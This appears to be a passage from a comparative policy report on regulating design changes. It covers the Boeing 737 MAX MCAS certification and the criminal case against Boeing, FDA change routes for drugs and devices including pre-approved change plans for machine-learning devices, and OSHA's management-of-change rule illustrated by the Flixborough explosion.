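Around the time Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for crews. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had no formal process to ensure that specialists in operations, human factors and other fields agreed to the removal. Without the description, the FAA's training group could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn, and would not have known that anything was missing.

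The regulations require an FAA-approved flight manual to contain all the operating procedures, but the FAA's own guidance had let Boeing put most of them in a separate operating manual that did not need FAA approval. Boeing could therefore revise those procedures without asking the FAA.

Boeing also used the similarity of the two models to justify exceptions to current rules, including the rule on crew warnings. It argued that differences between the MAX and the NG might confuse pilots. That argument assumed MAX pilots would have experience on the NG, but Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight had started directly on the MAX.

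### Where the inquiries disagree

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The Department of Transportation OIG agreed that they had followed the established process. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure about some details and asked the FAA to recheck compliance with several requirements, including those for demonstrating a stall. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took two crashes of a compliant aircraft model within five months as proof that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

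The inquiries also give different reasons for the FAA's ignorance of MCAS. The technical review emphasised scattered documents, thin staffing and poor communication, and did not regard extensive delegation as unsafe in itself. The House committee blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions and a "culture of concealment", according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The committee also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning it had become too close to the company it regulated.

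Concealment could explain why the training group knew so little, but it does not explain well why Boeing's safety analysis stopped at Revision C, since the company had no reason to deceive its own engineers about the danger. The documents suggest the engineers sincerely thought the earlier analysis was enough.

The Fifth Circuit appeals court, which later considered the criminal case, gave a much simpler explanation in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), attributing the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. Better-informed pilots might have saved both aircraft, but a single faulty sensor could still have made MCAS push the nose down.

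### The 2020 Act and its effects

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 limited delegation, required the FAA to check assumptions about pilots, and imposed new disclosure duties on manufacturers. If a system moves an airliner's flight controls without a command from the crew, the manufacturer must tell the FAA how it works and how it can fail, and the manuals must explain it to pilots. The manufacturer must also disclose any handling problem that it relies on software to correct. These disclosure duties apply even where the FAA has delegated the work.

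The Act also requires the FAA to set several milestones during certification at which it assesses whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. At such a milestone, the FAA could have asked for a new analysis of Revision D. But the milestones will work only if FAA staff have the time and knowledge to recognise an important change.

There is little direct evidence of how well the new duties work. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation's inspector general made in 2021, but the inspector general's office still lists two as open. One is to update the changed product rule. The other is to set formal procedures for the FAA group that evaluates operations and training, including written records of its approvals.

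Progress on the pilot assumptions also looks incomplete. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the MAX. Those tests took place before the Act became law, but Airliner Watch (2023) reports that in May 2023 the Department of Transportation found the FAA still lacked quantifiable human factors data. Without such data, the FAA can require a manufacturer to justify its assumptions but has little to compare them with.

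### The criminal case

In January 2021, the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, which let it avoid trial if it kept to the terms. A jury acquitted one of the employees of fraud in 2022.

The department told the court in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). In May 2025, the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay $1.1 billion and take remedial measures.

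Prosecutors argued that a trial might end in acquittal and said that the families of 110 victims either supported a resolution before trial or did not oppose the agreement (Fortune, 2025). Judge O'Connor dismissed the case that November because the law did not allow the court to block the dismissal merely over a disagreement about the public interest. But he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025).

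On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit denied petitions from victims' families to overturn the agreement and the dismissal. A lawyer for the families objected on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that the court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now considered it too late. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The department can still refile the charge if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement.

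## Drugs and medical devices: tiered notification and pre-approved change plans

Boeing extended MCAS without the FAA's specialists learning what had changed. A US drug maker has less room to do this, because it must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every change to the conditions of its approval, however minor. The type of change determines when the firm must tell the FDA and whether it has to wait for an answer. The rules for medical devices leave more to the maker's own judgement. They also allow the maker of a device that uses machine learning to get approval for a set of changes before making them.

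### Four routes for a drug change

The rule for changing a drug's approved application, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR, 21 CFR 314.70), sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect its safety or effectiveness. Changes with substantial potential for harm are major, those with moderate potential are moderate, and those with minimal potential are minor. The FDA lets some moderate changes take effect sooner than others, so there are four routes in all.

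| Route | When the firm may distribute the changed drug | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the FDA approves a supplement to the application | A new way of sterilising an injectable drug |
| 30 days' notice | 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless it objects | Finishing a protein drug on a larger scale with different equipment |
| Notice on taking effect | As soon as the FDA receives the supplement | An extra purity test on each batch |
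| Annual report | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Replacing a mixer with one of the same design and operating principles |

Whichever route applies, the firm must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it distributes the resulting product. But good results do not by themselves move the change to a lighter route. For example, a firm that wants to sterilise an injection differently needs prior approval even if its tests of the new method went well, because a mistake could put bacteria into patients' blood. The rule lists many examples under each route, so a firm can usually tell which one applies before running any studies.

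The 30-day route gives the FDA a chance to correct a wrong classification before the product reaches patients. If the FDA decides within the 30 days that the change is major, the firm must wait for approval, and if information is missing, the firm must supply it before distributing the product. A reactor licensee, by contrast, may report a self-approved change up to two years after making it. The FDA's silence does not count as approval, which makes the route stricter than the 60-day rule for nuclear quality programmes. The FDA can still reject the supplement later and order the firm to stop distributing the drug.

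The protection is weaker for changes that a firm wrongly treats as minor. The annual report must describe each change and include any test data, but patients may have been taking the altered drug for months by the time the FDA reads it.

The rule also makes some safeguards easier to add than to remove. A firm can add a test to a drug's specifications as soon as it has notified the FDA, but it generally needs prior approval to remove one. If it is removing the test to match an official standard, 30 days' notice may be enough. It can strengthen most warnings on the label immediately if it has new evidence, but it needs approval to weaken them. Making additions easier is sensible for tests and warnings, since an extra test rarely makes a drug more dangerous, but it would be a poor rule for physical designs, where a feature that removes one hazard can introduce another.

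Firms can also agree with the FDA in advance on how they will test a change. For example, a firm that expects to replace production equipment several times over the next decade can submit a protocol for approval that specifies the tests it will run and the results it must achieve. If it follows the protocol when it makes such a change, it may be able to use a lighter route, because the agreed tests reduce the risk that a harmful effect will go unnoticed. The FDA's 2004 rule, *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application*, implemented a 1997 law. Device makers got a more ambitious version of this idea in 2022.

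### When a changed device needs a new submission

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Riskier devices generally need premarket approval, a fuller review of the evidence that they are safe and effective.

After clearance, the maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The FDA's examples are significant changes in design, material, energy source and manufacturing process. As with aircraft, the rule covers changes that could significantly improve safety or effectiveness as well as those that could significantly reduce them.

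The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "major" and "significant" differently. Its guidance therefore describes a procedure, which the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory summarises in *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*. The manufacturer first assesses the risks of the change, including any unintended consequences. If it finds a new risk, or a significant change to an existing one, it will probably need to make a submission. If it finds neither, it must still confirm its decision not to submit through routine testing of the changed device.

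For example, a maker might want to give a catheter a more slippery coating so that doctors can insert it more easily, but flakes of the coating might come off inside a blood vessel. If the old coating could not flake, this is a new risk, and the maker should expect to need a 510(k). Changing the colour of the catheter's packaging would not create this risk.

When the maker decides that it does not need a submission, it records its reasons in an internal note called a "letter to file". It does not send the letter to the FDA, which would normally see it only during an inspection. The maker must mention smaller changes in periodic reports for devices with premarket approval, but not for devices cleared through a 510(k), so oversight of changes to 510(k) devices depends heavily on inspectors. The FDA has lost many of the staff who support inspectors. The FDA Group (2025), in the trade newsletter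 *RA/QA News Roll*, cited a ProPublica analysis that put the loss at more than 400 since the start of the Trump administration.

The 510(k) test has a useful safeguard against a series of small changes. Under an older FDA text, a maker must compare each new version with the device the FDA most recently cleared, counting all the changes since then together. If a maker has already adjusted the catheter's coating twice on its own authority, it must compare a third adjusted version with the cleared catheter, not with the second adjusted version. A design can still change a great deal through a series of approved supplements or clearances.

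### The Olympus duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube with a camera, which doctors pass through the mouth to the top of the small intestine. A small lever at the tip, called the elevator, helps them steer instruments. On earlier Olympus scopes, patients' fluids could get into the channel that holds the elevator's wire. Olympus sealed the channel in a new model, the TJF-Q180V, to lower the risk of infection. According to Schmidt Law, a US law firm, the company did not believe it needed a new application for this design.

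The FDA disagreed, and its recall record for the scope lists the cause as "No Marketing Application". Olympus did submit a 510(k) in November 2014, and the FDA cleared it 438 days later, on 15 January 2016, according to its database entry, *K143153 EVIS EXERA II Duodenovideoscope*. By then hospitals had been using the scope for years. Citeline's *FDA Clears Redesigned Olympus Duodenoscope As Olympus Readies To Replace Old Scopes* linked the scope to three years of outbreaks of drug-resistant bacteria, in which hundreds of patients in the United States and abroad fell ill or died.

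The seal could leak, and staff could not clean or disinfect the sealed area between patients, so fluid from one patient might infect the next. The FDA cleared a version of the scope with a redesigned elevator mechanism, and the same day Olympus wrote to its customers to arrange replacements. The recall covered 4,436 scopes. Infection Control Today reported that Olympus also planned to inspect every scope each year for wear on the seal.

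Olympus's original decision is understandable if one considers only the seal's purpose, since a working seal would keep fluids out. But an assessment of unintended consequences would also have had to consider a failed seal, which could let fluid collect behind it where cleaning could not reach. The older scopes had no such sealed space, so this risk was new, and under the FDA's guidance that points towards a submission.

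A timely review might not have prevented the outbreaks, because the seal could deteriorate with use and tests on new scopes might have missed this. But it would have given reviewers a reason, before thousands of scopes were in use, to ask how hospitals would clean the channel after a leak. The FDA might also have learned more from Olympus afterwards. According to a Senate report cited by Schmidt Law, the company knew in early 2012 that design flaws could cause infections but did not promptly warn the agency.

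### Approving future changes in advance

The 510(k) test is more burdensome for software that uses machine learning. Retraining a model on data from more patients may make it more accurate, but it can also change the model's results in ways that matter for safety, so the maker might need a new submission each time. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper for a society of surgeons, warns that repeated reviews could delay improvements that would help patients.

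The FDA suggested a way around this in a 2019 discussion paper, and in December 2022 Congress gave it a legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan when it submits a device for review. The plan describes changes that would normally need a new submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

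By law, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't win approval for an inadequate device by promising to improve it later. A device cleared through a 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. The FDA may require the plan to include performance standards, labelling, and a duty to notify people if the device does not work as intended.

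Only the version of a device that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate for later devices. Without this rule, a maker could update a device several times and then use the latest version, which the FDA had never examined, as the starting point for a new product. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later 510(k).

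The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. The FDA Group reported that the agency had removed references to the Biden administration's AI policies. The 2024 version had cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, for example. The guidance covers devices that use AI, although section 515C also applies to other devices. The guidance is not binding on manufacturers or the FDA, but the limits in the law are.

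### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the maker plans. The FDA recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the maker can test. They might include retraining the model to improve its accuracy, making it work with another manufacturer's scanner, or adapting it to a group of patients within the population it already serves. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A model that adapts to each hospital is harder to assess because there may soon be hundreds of versions.

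The second part is the modification protocol, which describes how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers collecting data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance, and releasing the update. The maker sets its acceptance criteria in advance and links every change on the list to the tests that will support it.

The developers must not use the test data while they are building the model. If they tried ten versions on the same patients and kept the one with the best score, some of its apparent advantage would probably be luck. A maker that plans to use the same test data more than once therefore has to consider how to prevent this. The FDA also recommends comparing each update with the latest version, to see whether the update has made anything worse, and with the original device, to see how much the device has changed in total.

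The third part, the impact assessment, describes each change's benefits and risks and how the tests would control those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, one update might make a model faster and another might let it accept lower-quality images. Each could be harmless alone, but the faster model might do badly on the lower-quality images.

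### A monitor with fewer false alarms

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units. It analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms, but a model can easily do this by sounding the alarm less often, and so miss patients who need help.

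The plan therefore contains two performance limits. The false alarm rate must fall significantly, and the model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's sensitivity. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original detects 92% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points:

lowest acceptable sensitivity = 92% − 2% = 90%

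The maker retrains the model and tests it on about 2,500 emergencies that the developers have not used. False alarms fall sharply, and the model detects 91.5% of the emergencies. If the 92% is treated as exact, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 90.4% to 92.6%. The whole interval is above 90%, so the update passes. The maker can release it without a new submission after updating the labelling, telling users about the change and documenting it in its own quality system.

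With only 750 emergencies, the same score of 91.5% would not have been enough, because the interval would have run from about 89.5% to 93.5% and the maker could not have ruled out a sensitivity below the limit. A plan has to specify the statistical test as well as the margin, or a maker could pass by quoting the score alone.

The FDA then describes an update that falls outside the plan. The maker retrains the model again, and its sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same. But the maker notices that the model can now also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise the device for this purpose. The maker needs a new submission because the plan contains no methods for testing such predictions.

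Even if the new model predicts instability very well, doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm. They might start treating patients who still looked well, some of whom would never have become unstable, and nobody has measured how often that would happen. Even excellent results on the plan's tests can't show whether the new use is safe. This version would also have missed the plan's original target, since it did not reduce false alarms.

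### Changes the plan does not cover

All changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. They must generally also keep its indications (the patients and conditions it is for), because the FDA believes it could not easily judge most changes to these in advance. It might make an exception for a change that specifies use with an additional component. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for a model to learn on its own or for a maker to replace it. The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, but suggests that makers set clear limits on what those updates can do.

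The FDA's example of software that analyses skin lesions shows how narrow a plan can be. The maker may extend the software to more smartphones if their cameras meet the minimum specifications and the software maintains its performance. The maker needs a new submission to use images from a heat-sensing camera, or to offer the software directly to patients, who might misunderstand a result that a doctor would question.

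A permitted change can also fall outside the plan if the maker doesn't test it as the protocol specifies. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows the maker to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. The maker does so, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in the protocol. The maker needs a new submission even though the plan lists the change.

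If an update fails its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and not release the update. It may test again only if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, which might include a damaged data file but not a model that performed poorly. The maker also cannot loosen the criteria on its own, because the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission. The Department of Energy protects its contractors' change procedures in a similar way.

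The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that the reissued guidance still requires a new submission when a change is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's methods or criteria. If a maker departs from the plan without a new submission, the device would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court injunction.

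Under the guidance, the maker should also tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised change plan, and that updates may alter its performance, its inputs or how people use it. After an update, the maker should describe what it changed, what data it used, how well the device now performs, and how it will inform users, for example through a version history. The labelling should not mention improvements that the maker hasn't made yet, because a doctor might assume that the device already has them.

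The FDA also recommends that the public summary of its decision cover the planned changes, the test methods and the performance requirements. Makers can leave out trade secrets, so outsiders may learn that an update had to pass a test without learning enough to judge whether the test was demanding.

### How makers use the plans

Makers could use pre-approved change plans for many devices. The number of AI devices authorised by the FDA grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper that proposes a system for overseeing changes to medical AI, puts the total at more than 1,500 by June 2026. These totals include devices without plans, so they don't measure how widely makers have adopted plans. When the FDA finalised its guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that the agency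 had already authorised plans through all three of its main routes to market.

According to *AEGIS*, makers of these devices generally lock a model once it has been authorised, so it does not keep learning from patients, and later changes go through controlled testing. This weakens an argument often made for pre-approved change plans. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, for instance, presents AI models as evolving when they encounter new data, which makes a single round of testing inadequate. That is true of a model that keeps learning in use, but for a locked model the plan has the more modest benefit of letting the maker release a tested update sooner.

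The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. (Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears.) No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also had to confirm that the update was not significantly worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

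These demanding, specific conditions show that a plan can work much as the guidance describes. One update isn't enough to tell how specific plans usually are, or how often updates released under them later cause problems. Other countries may soon provide more experience, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

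### Failures that nobody foresaw

A plan's tests cover only the problems its writers anticipated. Suppose the intensive care monitor meets both its limits, but the retrained model has become worse at recognising instability in patients with pacemakers. If the protocol did not require separate results for those patients, a good overall average could hide the emergencies it missed. With a new submission, an FDA reviewer would see the results before the update reached hospitals and might ask about pacemakers, but the agency gives up that chance when it approves a plan in advance.

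The required tests are a good reply to part of this objection. The FDA can authorise a plan without predicting how each update will turn out, because the maker can release only the updates that pass. The FDA also limits plans to changes for which it thinks adequate tests exist, and it concedes that it cannot foresee everything by being reluctant to include new indications. Ordinary reviews also have this problem, since a 510(k) reviewer relies on tests that somebody chose beforehand and could also overlook pacemakers.

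The reply is much weaker once the device is in use. The FDA expects makers to monitor their devices after updates and suggests that they consider how to return to an earlier version if needed. These measures help with unforeseen failures only if people notice them. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline isn't a reportable event. If a monitor missed slightly more emergencies each year, staff might never trace an incident back to the software.

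The tests can also become outdated. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will keep their data relevant as patients and medical practice change, but the 2024 text sets no expiry date for a plan. The longer a maker relies on the same protocol, the more likely the device is to face conditions that neither the maker nor the FDA considered when they agreed on the tests.

Plans are therefore easiest to justify for updates like the one that reduced false alarms, because the maker and the FDA could name the likely harm in advance, measure it before release and agree on a limit for it. For a change whose main dangers are still unknown, acceptance criteria would offer little protection, and a new review is worth the delay.

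## Chemical plants: management of change without regulator approval

No federal safety regulator approves a US chemical plant's safety analysis or reviews changes to the plant in advance, even changes that create new dangers. The law requires the owner to have and follow a written procedure for changes, known as management of change. The owner decides what to change, judges the risk and approves the change, much as an AI developer does with its own framework.

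### The bypass at Flixborough

Management of change owes much to an explosion that wrecked the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974, killing 28 people on the site and injuring 36. The official Court of Inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), traced the explosion to a modification that the company had made two months earlier.

The plant made an ingredient of nylon. In one section, cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol, flowed through six reactors in a row at 155°C and a pressure of 8.8 kilograms per square centimetre. On 27 March, staff found the fifth reactor leaking from a crack about six feet long. At a meeting the next morning, managers and engineers decided to remove that reactor, connect the fourth directly to the sixth, and restart. Only one person there, an area engineer, was seriously concerned about restarting before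 anyone had found the cause of the crack or inspected the other reactors.

The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early that year, and the company had not filled the post. The remaining engineering staff, none of whom was a professionally qualified mechanical engineer, designed the bypass themselves.

The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The staff calculated that it could carry the flow and, as a straight pipe, withstand the pressure. But the two reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed two bends, and it sat between two flexible bellows. Under pressure, the assembly tended to turn, which pushed the bellows sideways, and a thrust of about 38 tonnes tended to buckle the pipe at its joints. Nobody calculated either effect. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the relevant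 British Standard or the bellows maker's guide, which made clear that such a pipe needed proper support. The area engineer had sketched supports, but the company never installed them, and the pipe rested on scaffold poles meant only to hold it during assembly.

The bypass was ready by the evening of 29 March. Staff tested it for leaks at a pressure of 9, although the safety valves would not open until 11. The British Standard called for a test above 11. The Court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and averted the disaster. The bypass failed during a restart on 1 June, under conditions slightly more severe than it had previously been exposed to but no worse than careful operators might allow.

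The Court did not think anyone had knowingly put production ahead of safety. The staff wanted to restart and thought the bypass was a routine plumbing job. The Court recommended that firms design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that, after any significant modification to a hazardous pressure system, a person the authorities recognised as competent should inspect and test the system before the firm used it again. The US rule has no equivalent to the second recommendation.

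### What the US rule requires

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued the rule in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The current text is in the eCFR as 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It covers processes that involve more than set quantities of listed chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which focuses on people and the environment outside the plant, modelled its 1996 rule on OSHA's standard, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The EPA rule's provisions on training and document updates, which appear in J. J. Keller's *Management of change*, closely follow OSHA's.

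The firm writes its own baseline. It compiles information on its chemicals, equipment and safe operating limits, and a team, which must include at least one employee who knows the process, then analyses what could go wrong. The firm must update this analysis at least every five years, but it does not need OSHA's approval for it. It must also document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". This gives inspectors a standard that does not depend on the firm's analysis, such as the codes for pipes and pressure vessels.

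Paragraph (l) of the rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before making one, the firm must address five points:

1. the technical basis for the change;
2. its effect on safety and health;
3. any changes to operating procedures;
4. how long the change needs to last;
5. who must authorise it.

The firm must train the affected employees and contractors before it starts the changed process, and update any safety information and operating procedures that the change affects. If the safety information changes, the firm must also do a pre-startup safety review. The review confirms that the construction matches the design specifications, the procedures are adequate, the operators have completed their training, and the firm has met the requirements for managing the change.

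Paragraph (l) sets no standard that a change must meet on any of the five points. A reactor licensee that finds a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident must ask the NRC for approval. A chemical company that finds the same increase has addressed the second point, and paragraph (l) allows it to go ahead once the person named in its own procedure agrees. Other parts of the rule, such as the one on engineering practices, may still prevent the change.

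### Replacing a pump

The procedure does not apply to a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?*, an article on a website for safety practitioners, points out that OSHA and the EPA defined this exemption but not "change". Plants therefore use the exemption to determine whether a modification must go through the procedure.

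Suppose a pump sends hot solvent into a pipe with a pressure limit of 12 bar. The pump wears out, and its maker no longer sells that model. A replacement has the same materials, connections and normal flow, but if someone closed a valve downstream, it could raise the pressure to 14 bar, while the old pump could raise it only to 10. A maintenance planner compares the materials, connections and flow, marks the job as a replacement in kind, and has the new pump installed that night. It runs well until someone closes the valve, which can push the pressure above the pipe's limit.

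The planner's reasoning would be familiar in the industry. According to the SAFTENG article, practitioners have for years treated a valve as a replacement in kind if its materials and its pressure and temperature ratings matched the old one's. The article challenges this habit. Whether the planner broke the rule depends on the specification. If it includes a maximum pressure, the new pump does not meet it. If it lists only materials, connections and flow, the exemption arguably applies. A less detailed specification therefore lets a firm replace more equipment without review.

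If the planner had treated the pump as a change, engineers would have had to explain why it suited the job and consider its effect on safety. That should have led them to compare its maximum pressure with the pipe's limit, and they might have chosen a smaller impeller or added a relief valve. They would then have revised the operating instructions, confirmed that the change was permanent, got the required signature and trained the operators. A new relief valve would also have changed the safety information, so the firm would have needed a pre-startup review.

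Nobody outside the company would normally see any of this. Paragraph (l) does not expressly require a separate record of each change or of the firm's reason for treating a replacement as in kind. An inspector can look for evidence in the firm's written procedure, updated drawings, training records and yearly certification that its operating procedures are current. But if the firm replaced a pump without following the process, the only record may be a purchase order.

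### Staffing and temporary repairs

Paragraph (l) does not mention staffing, so the loss of the works engineer at Flixborough would not clearly have counted as a change. Yet that loss left the company unable to judge the bypass properly. According to AIChE's *Flixborough Case History*, the inquiry implied that managers did not realise how the staff shortage was affecting the people working on the modification.

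In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates chemical accidents, recommended that OSHA amend its rule to cover mergers, staffing changes and budget cuts that could affect process safety. OSHA instead issued a memorandum in 2009. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that under the memorandum, firms must review such changes when they affect the chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities that the rule covers. The article bets that fewer than one in ten safety and human resources professionals had read the memorandum.

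This approach works reasonably well if a company cuts a night shift from five operators to four and has to rewrite its emergency shutdown procedure. It works badly if an experienced engineer leaves and no procedure changes, because the plant may have lost the only person who would have questioned the new pump.

Paragraph (l) covers temporary changes, since it requires the firm to consider how long a change needs to last. But the rule sets no maximum and does not make the firm's authorisation expire. Suppose a plant clamps a leaking pipe until a shutdown planned for six months later. If the company postpones the shutdown for a year, somebody has to notice that the clamp will be in place for longer than the analysis assumed. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* advises firms to set and monitor time limits because temporary changes otherwise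 tend to become permanent, but firms do not have to follow this advice. A Department of Energy contractor that continues to operate with a known problem under a justification for continued operation faces a firmer limit, because the department must approve the arrangement and its end point.

Even the crack at Flixborough came from a makeshift measure. Mundy recounts in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that staff had sprayed cooling water onto the reactor to deal with an earlier small leak. The water contained nitrates, which corroded the steel. Nobody at the plant had understood this danger, so a form asking about the effects of the spray might not have revealed it.

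### Accidents and inspections

A plant can also complete the procedure and miss the hazard. In 2013, an explosion at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killed two workers. A heat exchanger burst when hot water heated it while it was cut off from its pressure relief valve. The Chemical Safety Board traced the explosion partly to valves that Williams had installed in 2001, which could cut off the exchanger in this way. The company had reviewed the valves under its management of change procedure, but the review did not deal with this danger effectively.

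Cases like this cannot show how often management of change fails. The Board investigates accidents, and firms do not have to report their changes to OSHA or the EPA, so there is no national total to compare the failures with. Counts of violations cannot show the failure rate either, because they depend on which plants inspectors visit and what they look for. A better study would take a random sample of changes, including those that firms had called replacements in kind, and have independent engineers reassess them.

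OSHA enforces the rule through inspections. It can order a firm to correct a violation and can impose a fine, which the firm may contest. In 2025, the maximum fine was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. At a large plant, a day's lost production may cost more than even the higher fine. Inspectors can readily prove that a firm had no procedure or did not train its operators, but they find it much harder to prove that an analysis was too weak, because paragraph (l) does not specify how thorough it must be. The firm also audits its own compliance at least every three years.

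### The federal rules in 2025 and 2026

OSHA has been considering a revision of its rule since December 2013. It completed a review of the effects on small businesses in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022, according to SAFTENG's *OSHA's progress in revising the PSM Standard*. In September 2025, it moved the project to its list of long-term actions, as J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported. J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* covers a later agenda, which kept the project on that list and set dates for other rules as late as December 2026.

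The EPA expanded its rule in 2017, cut it back in 2019 and expanded it again in 2024, with lawsuits each time, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026). In February 2026, the agency proposed cutting it back again, in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The proposal covers 14 subjects, including employee participation and third-party audits, but not management of change. The audits still matter here because an outside auditor is one of the few people not employed by a firm who might examine its change records. The Office of Management and Budget lists the proposal's estimated savings as roughly $235 million to $242 million a year. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) said a final rule was expected later in the year.

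The EPA wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that its requirements reduce accidental releases. Asking for such data is reasonable in principle, but the data would be very hard to produce for management of change. Without a record of how many changes firms make and how many they review, nobody can easily measure what the reviews prevent.

The Chemical Safety Board's future has also been in doubt. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that President Trump had moved to abolish it before a storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, in May 2026. The Board was still working that November, when it renewed a warning about equipment for shutting off chemical leaks from a safe distance. It can only make recommendations, and its July 2024 recommendations to the EPA and OSHA on this subject remained open, according to *Chemical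 Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

### Would a procedure have stopped the bypass?

If Nypro had followed a procedure like OSHA's, it would have had a fair chance of avoiding the disaster. Someone would have had to write down the technical basis for the bypass, and the pre-startup review would have required a design specification, which did not exist. The work would also have taken longer, and the Court believed, though it could not be certain, that with a few more days the staff would have recognised at least some of the problems.

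But the same people would have done the analysis. They could have truthfully written that the pipe was wide enough for the flow and that a straight pipe of that kind would withstand the pressure. Someone who thinks a job is plumbing will probably analyse it that way. They also had a reason not to look for complications. An article published by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, points out that finding a fault in the chosen design can mean restarting the change process, with further delay.

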